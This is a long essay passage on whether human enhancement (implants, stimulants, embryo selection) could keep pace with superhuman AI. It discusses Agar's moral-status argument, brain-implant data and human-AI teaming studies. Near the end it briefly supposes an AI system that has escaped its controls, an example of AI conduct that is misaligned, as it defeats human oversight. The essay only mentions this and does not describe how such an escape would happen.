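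Agar thinks post-persons would probably recognise a moral status higher than ours because there are already three levels. Rocks have no status, sentient animals such as cats have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so he finds it unlikely that the series stops at human beings. He admits that three examples are a small base for an induction. A further difficulty is that each step up brings a new kind of ability. Cats, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike cats, can reason about right and wrong. A post-person who only reasoned faster and more accurately might not have taken such a step.

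### Why higher status could harm ordinary people

Anyone who rescues a cat from a burning building and leaves a person to die makes a serious moral mistake. Fleck explains that, if Agar is right, anyone, including an ordinary person, would make the same mistake by saving an ordinary person instead of a post-person.

Fires like this are rare, and Agar is more concerned about everyday uses of lower-status beings. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he accepts that it can be right to sacrifice a few people in a supreme emergency, such as power station workers whose deaths would stop a reactor from destroying a town. He calls it a supreme opportunity when a sacrifice would only bring others a great benefit, such as a medical discovery. People don't accept sacrificing a person in these cases, but they do accept sacrificing animals, as in lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for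 human diseases. Post-persons might find ordinary humans ideal subjects for research into post-person illnesses, because the two would be closely related.

Post-persons would have higher moral status than ordinary people, but whether ordinary people would lose their moral protection as a result depends on why they have it now. They would keep it if it rests on their ability to reason, but lose it if it rests on no other being having higher status. Agar prefers the second explanation because, in the cases he knows of, higher-status beings are allowed to use lower-status ones, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. But a Kantian could explain those cases equally well by saying that the lower-status beings lack protection because they can't reason.

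Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly and sacrifice ordinary people only when morality allowed it. The victims could therefore complain only about whoever had created the post-persons. He argues that nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people should avoid creating beings whose needs would take priority over their own. He doesn't expect the victims to receive much in return, and compares them to monkeys, which no hospital would treat before a human patient even though they have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease.

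Critics make use of this assumption about good behaviour. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that humans often mistreat animals, so the proper comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only as morality permits. Animals in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed. Fleck draws a related point from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people badly underrate the moral importance of animals. If Singer is right, beings with greater moral insight than ours would notice this error and would probably treat ordinary people better than people treat animals.

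That reply is a good reason to doubt the worst predictions, but it doesn't remove the risk, because wiser beings might also conclude that Singer is wrong. Agar's argument needs only a moderate chance of a very bad result, much as governments have reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions without being certain of disaster. Ingmar Persson (2013) disputes this step in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*. He grants Agar's other main claim and addresses only whether the consequences are bad enough to require prevention.

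Douglas also argues that the harm could be outweighed even if nobody compensated the victims. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add people to a world of animals. People would make the animals' lives worse, but many people would have rich lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should refuse. Post-persons might likewise have lives good enough to justify the harm to everyone else. Those who became post-persons would also gain, provided they survived the change, because others would have less right to sacrifice them. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that ordinary people could lose some immunity from harm without the overall distribution of immunity becoming any worse. An ordinary person could accept all of this and still prefer not to be harmed.

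Some of the dangers don't depend on moral status. Fleck reports Agar's worry that healthy, well-off people would refuse to join early trials of anti-ageing treatments, so researchers would pay the poor and desperate to take the risks. Fleck agrees that this would be immoral if it were the only way to develop the treatments. Brennan describes the philosopher Alfred Archer's concern about people whose moral behaviour is enhanced. If they set a higher standard, everyone else might earn more blame and less praise than they do now, or be excused as children are.

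Agar's article discusses enhanced humans and doesn't extend the worry to AI systems. But his account of status doesn't depend on human ancestry. He accepts that a sheep given human mental powers by cybernetic means would deserve the protections due to a person. An AI system that reasoned far better than any human might therefore also qualify for higher status, unless status also requires consciousness. If it did qualify, refusing enhancement would not keep ordinary people safe, and Agar's advice to avoid creating beings with higher status would apply to AI developers.

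## AI as a tool outside the body compared with changes to the brain

Agar wants the cures and discoveries that superhuman abilities could bring, but he would rather get them from machines than become superhuman himself. *Truly Human Enhancement* distinguishes externalising enhancement, which puts the extra power into a separate tool, from internalising enhancement, which puts it into a person's body or brain. He thinks tools are usually the better way to pursue external goods, because they leave people's own capacities largely unchanged, along with the internal goods that depend on those capacities.

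### Why a tool may be better than an alteration

Suppose a builder needs a trench. He could hire a mechanical digger or, if surgeons knew how, get arms as strong as one. Either would dig the trench, but the digger can be far more powerful because its designers don't have to attach it to a human skeleton. He can also switch to a better model when one comes out, and his hands can still do delicate things like buttoning a child's coat.

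Most of these advantages carry over to thinking. An AI system that searches for new drugs can run on a warehouse full of computers, while a skull has very little spare room. Implants also carry risks that a program on a screen does not. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage, and add that someone who hijacked a brain-stimulating implant could interfere with its owner's thoughts.

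Erler and Müller also doubt that most tools enhance their users. A calculator does a long multiplication for its user, who is no better at arithmetic afterwards. They reserve "enhancement" for changes in how a person functions, and use "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves people's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the people themselves. On these definitions, an average player with a chess program on her phone has superhuman augmentation but no enhancement.

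A device's location does not settle whether it is a tool or a change to the brain. Erler and Müller compare a brain-computer interface that stimulates the brain to improve concentration with one that only alerts its user when her attention wanders. Both read the brain, but the second works much like an alarm clock. An implant that passed requests to a chatbot would likewise be a tool, even though it was inside the body.

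### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind.

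Not every tool counts as part of its user's mind. Erler and Müller cite Clark's conditions, which are that the person can rely on having the resource and typically uses it, more or less automatically accepts what it tells them, and can easily get the information when they need it. A library book meets none of these conditions. A phone meets the first and last for many people, and an AI assistant that its user always carried and never doubted would meet all three.

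If Clark and Chalmers are right, Agar's preferred route could lead to radical enhancement without surgery, because a superhuman assistant could become part of an ordinary person's mind. Agar could reject this extended-mind thesis, which Erler and Müller describe as controversial. But he has a better reply, since his case against radical enhancement depends on whether people would lose activities they value, not on whether the technology is inside the body. A woman with a pocket chess computer can put it away and play a friend on equal terms. She could do the same with an implant that had a reliable off switch, whereas consulting an external assistant before every move would spoil the game.

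This reply makes his distinction less sharp, because the test becomes whether a person can put the device aside and still do what she cares about. Most tools pass that test more easily than most implants would, so his advice still holds as a rule of thumb.

The extended-mind thesis, which holds that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind, raises a problem for people who want to merge with AI through implants. If a notebook can be part of a mind, so can a phone, and merging needs no surgery. If a phone cannot, defenders of implants have to explain why the same computer would become part of its owner once it was inside her skull. Musk's explanation is that an implant would exchange information with her brain fast enough.

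### How quickly people can express their thoughts

Engineers measure the speed of a connection in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂N bits, so picking one of about a thousand options takes 10 bits and picking one of about a million takes 20, which is why twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among a million.

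Two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist who copies out 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which gives:

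2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The estimate of a typist's information rate leaves out how hard the typist strikes the keys, because that makes no difference to the text. Meister put it another way to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that in the next second the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters, which is about 10 bits.

To check whether slow fingers explain why people manage only about 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which the hands do little. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Some of their other measurements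 are higher, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages, so 10 is a rough figure. Even 50 would be a tiny fraction of the billion or so bits per second that the senses take in. By comparison, a high-quality YouTube video streams at about 8 million, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

Musk and the biologists Zheng and Meister agree that a typist sends about 10 bits per second, but disagree about why. Musk blames the body, saying, "You just can't communicate through your fingers." Zheng and Meister think the limit is in thinking itself. They suggest that because a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, it feels as though all of them were there at once. They call this "the Musk illusion" and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone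 already allows.

Other scientists have questioned how much the estimate covers. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, gives the example that describing the position of 14 major joint groups ten times a second, with only ten possible positions each, takes about 465 bits per second.

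Neither objection is enough to support Musk's case for implants, which depends on people forming plans or ideas much faster than they can speak or type. The signals that keep a walker upright are not thoughts she is waiting to express. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026) points out that the existing measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out such a fast stream of ideas, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

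### What implants can do now

The table compares ordinary communication with implants. The text rates for Zheng and Meister's examples and for Neuralink typing all assume one bit per character, so they are comparable. Neuralink's cursor figures instead measure how fast a person can select targets on a screen.

| Method | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
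| Comfortable narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | About 5 |
| Neuralink typing with imagined finger movements | Up to 40 words a minute | About 3 |
| Ordinary computer mouse | Not applicable | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink cursor, best participants | Not applicable | Over 10 |

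Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) gives the cursor and typing figures for Neuralink. One participant, Nick, passed 10 bits per second within his first week, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes him using the implant to feed himself with a robot arm. This is a large gain for a man who cannot use his hands, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get the cursor control they already have with a mouse.

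Brain implants have become much more reliable. According to Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, used a research implant at home for nearly two years. It decoded his attempted speech with over 99% word accuracy without researchers present. Neuralink has trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, as The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports. In one experiment, its engineers adapted one participant's model for another by changing only 1% of its settings, and it outperformed the second participant's usual system.

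In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that companies use to seek approval for sale. The trial will test whether patients can control digital devices by thought, and how safe and reliable the implant is over time, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). More than 30 people had received the implant by then, up from 21 in January. Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the permission does not cover selling it. Chinese regulators had already approved an implant from the company Neuracle in March 2026, according to the blog Live in the Future. It lets people with spinal injuries work a robotic glove by thinking about moving a hand.

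All of this work aims to restore lost abilities. Merge Labs, Altman's company, expects its work to take decades. The highest speed claimed for an implant comes from Paradromics, which says its device exceeded 200 bits per second in a benchmark, 10 to 20 times what Neuralink or the BrainGate research group has shown in trials. But the benchmark measures how much information the device can collect, so it does not show that a user could express her thoughts any faster.

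### What a faster connection would add

Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The first is an implant's physical capacity, which is set by its electrodes and how quickly they record. The second is the smaller amount of information about brain activity that software can decode from those recordings. The third is the part of that information that the person means to say and would stand by. Adding electrodes directly increases the first quantity but may do little for the third.

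When someone is choosing a word, several candidates may be active in her brain, including some she will reject. She may also be reading silently or holding back a rude remark. A device that transmitted all of this would send more bits, but not all of them would be things she meant to say, and she would need time to confirm which ones were. Jiang therefore expects large early gains, as implants bypass damaged nerves and correct errors, followed by sharply diminishing returns.

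Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that screens already put information from the internet into people's brains. The visual system is very good at absorbing written words. An implant would do better only if it linked new information to what a person already knows and believes, and nobody understands how the brain stores knowledge well enough to do that. Keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels are also hard to beat as ways of getting information out of the brain.

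Jiang similarly argues that copying a concert pianist's brain activity into a beginner would not enable the beginner to play, because the pattern suits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which depend less on the body than skills do, could be written directly into the brain. If they could, an implant would have an advantage over a screen.

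Angle makes the best argument for faster connections between brains and computers, and it doesn't depend on keeping up with AI. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw conveys one bit of information. A paralysed player could tell a robot "left" or "right" and get the same score, but he would miss the fun of throwing. Hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is likewise a poor substitute for seeing it. Angle sells implants, but he is surely right that people who have lost their sight or movement want the experience as well as the right answer. His argument gives healthy people no comparable reason for surgery, because they can already see and move.

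A better connection between brain and computer would not by itself make people equal to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what use it would be to control ten computers with one's mind if an AI could run a million of them ten thousand times faster. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T Ford. Such a horse is possible in principle, but engineers would have built fast cars long before anyone finished it.

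### Adding processors or brain tissue

If people are limited by their thinking rather than their fingers, they would have to add to the part that thinks. In Kitamura's model, a machine alone cannot do this because the brain can take in only a limited amount of its output, while added brain tissue can do it but puts the person's identity at risk.

Kitamura therefore favours combining the two. A person who also has a machine needs less added tissue to reach a given total, so the risk to identity is lower. Suppose the natural brain counts as 1 and a person needs a total of 8. With tissue alone she must add 7 units. If her brain does half the work, she adds only 3 units of tissue and 4 of machine. The advantage is short-lived, though. When the required total doubles to 16, keeping half the work in the brain means adding 7 units of tissue. If AI doubled in ability every year, the combination would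 postpone that much added tissue by one year. The alternative is to let the brain's share shrink with each doubling.

Researchers are already trying to use living cells to connect brains with machines. On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made from neurons (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would send signals back. This could do less damage than the current implant, whose threads displace tissue as they go in. But these neurons would connect the brain to a machine, so the design does not yet supply the extra thinking tissue that Kitamura's model needs.

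### Who does the thinking in a merged system

In October 2026 a participant in Neuralink's speech trial tested something close to a merger. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer on its own. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, Neuralink presents this as a first glimpse of what a faster link would allow. The system was a prototype with one user, and the company has published no figures on its speed, accuracy or reliability, as Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes.

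The implant makes a great difference to a man who cannot speak. But he still sets the task and Grok does it, as happens when anyone else types a request to an AI agent. A woman who asks a colleague to write a report has not written it herself, and that would be equally true if she sent the request through an implant instead of by email.

A merged system could easily become more lopsided. At 10 bits per second, a person awake for 16 hours could give a machine at most about 72 kilobytes of guidance a day, less than a typical phone photograph, while the machine might perform trillions of operations every second.

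A person who gives an AI only a very small signal can still be in control. A head of state who approves or refuses a treaty conveys one bit, and the decision is hers if she understands what she is signing. But if the treaty is far too complicated for her, the AI has to summarise it, and the summary determines what she knows when she decides. She could have a second AI check the summary, but she would then be relying on that one. Paying more attention would help only up to the limit of what she can take in.

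Musk would object that most of a brain's work already happens without its owner's attention. People don't choose how their visual system recognises a face, but they still say they recognised it. On his comparison with the limbic system, the AI would be one more layer that works unnoticed. The comparison is fair for speed and awareness. But a person's visual system developed along with the rest of her, and no company can alter it overnight with a software update. If a company could change the machine layer's goals, she would have less reason to call the layer's decisions her own, however fast the connection.

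Clark's conditions for counting an outside resource as part of a person's mind create a problem for anyone who hopes that a superhuman AI will qualify. One condition is that the person accepts what the resource tells her more or less automatically, so the better the system meets it, the less she checks the system's answers. This is harmless in trivial matters such as a museum's address. In a decision about war or marriage, however, she would be calling the machine's judgement her own because she had stopped judging the matter herself.

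Angle describes the choice as one between being the driver and being a passenger. A user who wants to remain the driver has to do some of the work herself, which slows her and the AI down. A person merged with AI who did that work would gain less over rivals than proponents of the keep-pace argument expect, while one who left it to the AI would gain a great deal but do little of the thinking. People who use AI on a screen face the same choice without needing an operation.

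### How well people work with separate AI systems

Chess provided famous early evidence that people and machines could do better together than alone. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which each grandmaster could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer. This held only until the programs improved so much that human partners had little to add.

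Research in other fields fits the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by a modest but real 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them usually improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

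They also found losses in decision-making tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, though only about a tenth of their results came from creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's much stronger systems. With stronger AI, human partners would probably lower the quality of the result in more tasks. An implant would not prevent that, because a doctor with a faster connection to the AI could still overrule its better diagnosis.

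People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial for the research organisation METR, Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well and decided at random when they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The programmers' mistaken impression is harder to dismiss, and someone deciding whether to have an implant would be relying on the same sort of impression.

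### Whether people lose skills when machines do the work

Agar's preference for tools may be too optimistic in assuming that they leave people's own capacities intact. Erler and Müller discuss the worry that people who hand over their moral and practical reasoning to an AI advisor will lose the ability through lack of practice. They think this loss matters in some areas but not in others. Their character Theodore wants to save for retirement and has no wish to learn about investing, so he loses nothing he values by leaving his investments to an advisor. But if he left every serious moral choice to a machine and could only repeat its reasons, he would have failed to develop something important in himself.

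Recent studies suggest that the worry applies to ordinary work too. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, 795 before the clinics introduced such a system and 648 afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

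Learners may be more vulnerable because they have not yet acquired the skill. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one. On an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving away answers. They did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

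Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found something similar in adults. In their study, which the AI company Anthropic published, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to remember more than those who had it write the code.

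These results support the reply that Erler and Müller think strongest, which is that an AI advisor need not replace its user's reasoning. It can ask questions, as Socrates did, or warn someone that she is too tired to decide well. She can also treat its advice like a friend's and reject it when she has a better reason. But AI tools don't always support reasoning in these ways. In the Turkish study, the ordinary chatbot was easier to use than the one that gave hints, and it left its users worse prepared.

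Erler and Müller nevertheless expect that narrow superhuman systems will strengthen the reasons for a genuine fusion of people and machines, as more human skills become obsolete. Fusion would help with lost skills only if it made the person better at the work. An implant that delivered answers would leave its owner as short of practice as the students were, and she might not notice until it failed. A hospital that worries about its doctors' ability to spot adenomas can easily switch off a program on a screen one morning a week, but it would be much harder to do this with a device that its owner has come to regard as part of her own mind.

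## What enhancement within the human range could achieve against superhuman AI

Agar advises leaving superhuman work to tools, but he still allows people to enhance themselves up to the top of the human range, or a little past it. Most moderates grant that this would not close the gap with superhuman AI. It might still narrow the gap, or help people decide better how to respond to it. Stimulant drugs and embryo selection are the two enhancements whose effects are easiest to quantify.

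### Stimulant drugs

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which causes daytime sleepiness, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention disorders. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones, Sumnall and colleagues, 2020) pooled experiments on healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Overall, modafinil raised performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21. Gains of that size would move a person of average ability from the 50th percentile to about the 55th with modafinil and the 58th with methylphenidate. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

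Some older estimates were much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, mentions a meta-analysis that found an effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate. The review still concludes that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

Laboratory tests of memory and attention are much simpler than most intellectual work, so a trial with chess players is more informative. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues gave 39 male players each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, without telling them which they were taking. The players then played 15-minute games against a chess program set to their own strength. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved the results. On all three, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. When the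 researchers excluded those games and adjusted for game length, players scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo in the remaining 2,876.

Leaving out the games lost on time makes the drugs look better than they were, because the drugs caused many of those losses. But the result without those games may be a fair guide to work without tight time limits, such as writing a report over several weeks. Klaus Lieb, who led the trial, put the gain at about 5% per game, which is what a player would get from always playing white (ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017)). He thought it could lift a player from 5,000th in the world to 3,500th. The researchers called the study small and said that others should repeat it before anyone drew firm conclusions.

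*Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026), a German review of doping in chess, estimates that doping would gain a player about half a point in a nine-round tournament. It lists risks including a racing heart, high blood pressure, insomnia and dependence. A healthy person who took stimulants for years to keep up with AI would be accepting these risks for a gain that a rival could get from a good night's sleep.

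### Embryo selection

Parents who choose among embryos can expect a gain that depends on how many embryos they have, how much the embryos differ and how well a genetic test predicts the differences:

G = m(n) × s × r

G is the expected gain in IQ points over picking an embryo at random, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The term s is the spread in IQ points among sibling embryos, and r is the predictor's accuracy, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

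With ten embryos, m(n) is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, made the best-known estimate of the gain by simulating ten million couples. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they used a spread of 7.5 points, a cautious choice since siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of between 7 and 11. Their result for the best of ten was a gain of 11.5 points, which is 1.54 × 7.5 and therefore assumes a perfect predictor. An accuracy of 0.3 gives:

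1.54 × 7.5 × 0.3 ≈ 3.5 points

An accuracy of 0.3 is roughly right for the public predictors of the early 2020s, but it isn't directly comparable to the figures geneticists more often report. The spread of 7.5 points covers only genetic differences, so the accuracy used with it is how well the test predicts a child's genetic endowment. Geneticists more often report the share of variation in measured IQ that a predictor explains. Genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people, so the spread to use with those figures is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points.

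According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the technology, the best public predictor explained 4.9% of IQ variation within families. The predictor's accuracy is the square root of that share, or 0.22, so the formula gives a gain of 3.6 points. The essay puts the ceiling for predictors of this kind at 14%, which would give a gain of about 6 points. For comparison, the same person's scores on two tests taken a month apart differ by an average of 8 points.

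In 2026 a company reported a predictor that would pass this ceiling. Among siblings, it correlated at about 0.36 with the results of a short reasoning test, and at about 0.45 with general ability after the company corrected for the test's measurement error. The corrected figure implies a gain of about 7 points from selecting among ten embryos. Part of the improvement comes from the correction, which would also raise the ceiling. The company has kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot verify the predictor's accuracy. The predictor was about a third weaker for African Americans than for Americans of European descent.

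| Assumption about the predictor | Spread (IQ points) | Accuracy | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 7.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Illustrative | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Best public predictor in the critical essay | 10.6 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Ceiling in the critical essay | 10.6 | 0.37 | 6.1 |
| Company's 2026 predictor, corrected for test error | 10.6 | 0.45 | 7.3 |

Real parents would gain less than any of these figures suggest. An IVF cycle typically yields about five embryos, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis. The best one may not survive freezing, and the second-best may fail to implant. The analysis estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos with the best predictor of 2016, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points after allowing for the losses in two groups of real patients. A better predictor would raise those numbers but wouldn't prevent the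 losses. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer risk, notes that nobody has fully tested polygenic scores on embryos.

Choosing from more embryos would help only a little, because each further increase in the best score requires many more embryos. The critical essay estimates that selecting among ten embryos for educational success would add about ten months of schooling, and that adding another ten months would take a thousand embryos.

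Shulman and Bostrom also describe a much stronger method, iterated embryo selection. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat the cycle. Each cycle might take six months or less, so ten generations of breeding could take about five years. Nobody can do this in humans yet, and according to the cost-benefit analysis, it may not be feasible for decades. If it worked, the children could far exceed the human range, so Agar would count it as radical enhancement.

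With either method, however good the predictor, a child conceived today will not finish secondary school for almost two decades or be ready to do independent research until her mid-twenties. By then AI may have passed the level she was meant to reach.

### How large the gap is in chess

Chess has an established scale for comparing players, and machines passed the best humans long ago. The Elo rating system predicts the share of points that a player will win from the difference between two ratings:

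E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the number of rating points by which the player trails her opponent. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the players are equal, D is 0 and E is 50%. Wessendorf gives a rating of 2840 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and an estimate of about 3400 for the leading programs.

A grandmaster rated 2600 trails such a program by 800 points, so her expected score is about 1%, or one point from a hundred games. If an enhancement added 50 points to her rating, her expected score would rise to about 1.3%. Against a human opponent rated 2600, the same 50 points would raise it from 50% to 57%. The enhancement would therefore help her noticeably against human players but make almost no difference against the program.

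The stimulants in the chess trial would have a smaller effect. Between equal players, Lieb's 5% corresponds to about 35 rating points. Carlsen trails the programs by 560 points and would expect to score about 3.8% against them. An extra 35 points would raise that to about 4.6%.

Ratings for people and programs are not strictly comparable. People mainly play people and programs mostly play one another, so the two scales could differ by an unknown amount. There is also little evidence that the formula is accurate across such large gaps. But the best human would still be a clear underdog even if the true gap were half as wide.

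An ordinary phone improves a player's chess far more than any drug. Wessendorf describes the Latvian grandmaster Igor Rausis, who gained more than 200 rating points after turning 50. Officials later found that he had been analysing his games on a smartphone while he played, and he lost his grandmaster title. The phone helped him so much because it let him play moves he would never have found himself.

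Modest enhancement would help more in a field where AI is only slightly ahead. A player who trails by 50 Elo points and gains 50 goes from a 43% chance of winning to an even one. But this helps only while the two sides are close, and how long that lasts depends on how quickly AI improves.

### How quickly AI is improving

METR, which ran the trial with experienced programmers, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80% of the time, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year and nearly fivefold during a pregnancy. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that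 its current tasks cannot reliably measure systems that handle work of more than 16 hours, about the level the best systems had reached by then. The trend may therefore be hard to follow from now on, and it may not last.

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that experts wrote to test AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest section. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score was about 5% when Tier 4 was launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between the two scores, Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, so the scores are for different sets of problems. Still, a child conceived on the day of the launch would have been about five months old when AI reached the higher score.

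Neither measure covers everything that people do with their minds. FrontierMath, for example, uses problems with definite answers, unlike a minister's decision about whether to approve a new AI system. But the speed of progress on both measures matters for Kitamura's model. In that model, a 50% gain in human ability would give people seven more months if AI ability doubled every year, but just over two if it doubled every four months. The shorter figure is only illustrative, because task length is a different quantity from ability. There is also no agreed way to convert a few IQ points into a percentage gain in ability, though the gain would presumably be much smaller than 50%.

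### What modest gains could still do

Small gains in average ability can have a large effect at the top. If everyone's IQ rose by 3.5 points, the share of people who score 140 or more would nearly double, from about one in 260 to about one in 134. The number of people at a level that only one in a million reaches now would roughly triple, if the bell curve still holds that far from the average. If progress in a difficult science depends on a few exceptional people, such a gain might matter more than the small change in the average suggests.

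These figures assume that every couple uses embryo selection. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about a tenth of births in the United States. If a tenth of children gained 3.5 points each, the number of people above 140 would rise by only about 10%. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

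Adults could benefit sooner, and some of them work on problems that must be solved before superhuman AI arrives, including how to make AI systems follow human intentions and how to regulate the companies that build them. The chess trial suggests that stimulants might help with slow, careful work, such as checking a safety argument for hidden assumptions. But the players became slower and lost on time, so the trial gives no reason to expect better decisions from an official who has to respond overnight to an AI system that has escaped its controls.

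Enhancement also has simpler alternatives. If a drug made a thousand safety researchers 5% more productive, their employers could get the same extra work by hiring fifty more people of the same ability, without asking anyone to take it every day. AI tools may add more than either. The case for enhancement is strongest where the work needs ability that is rare and hard to hire.

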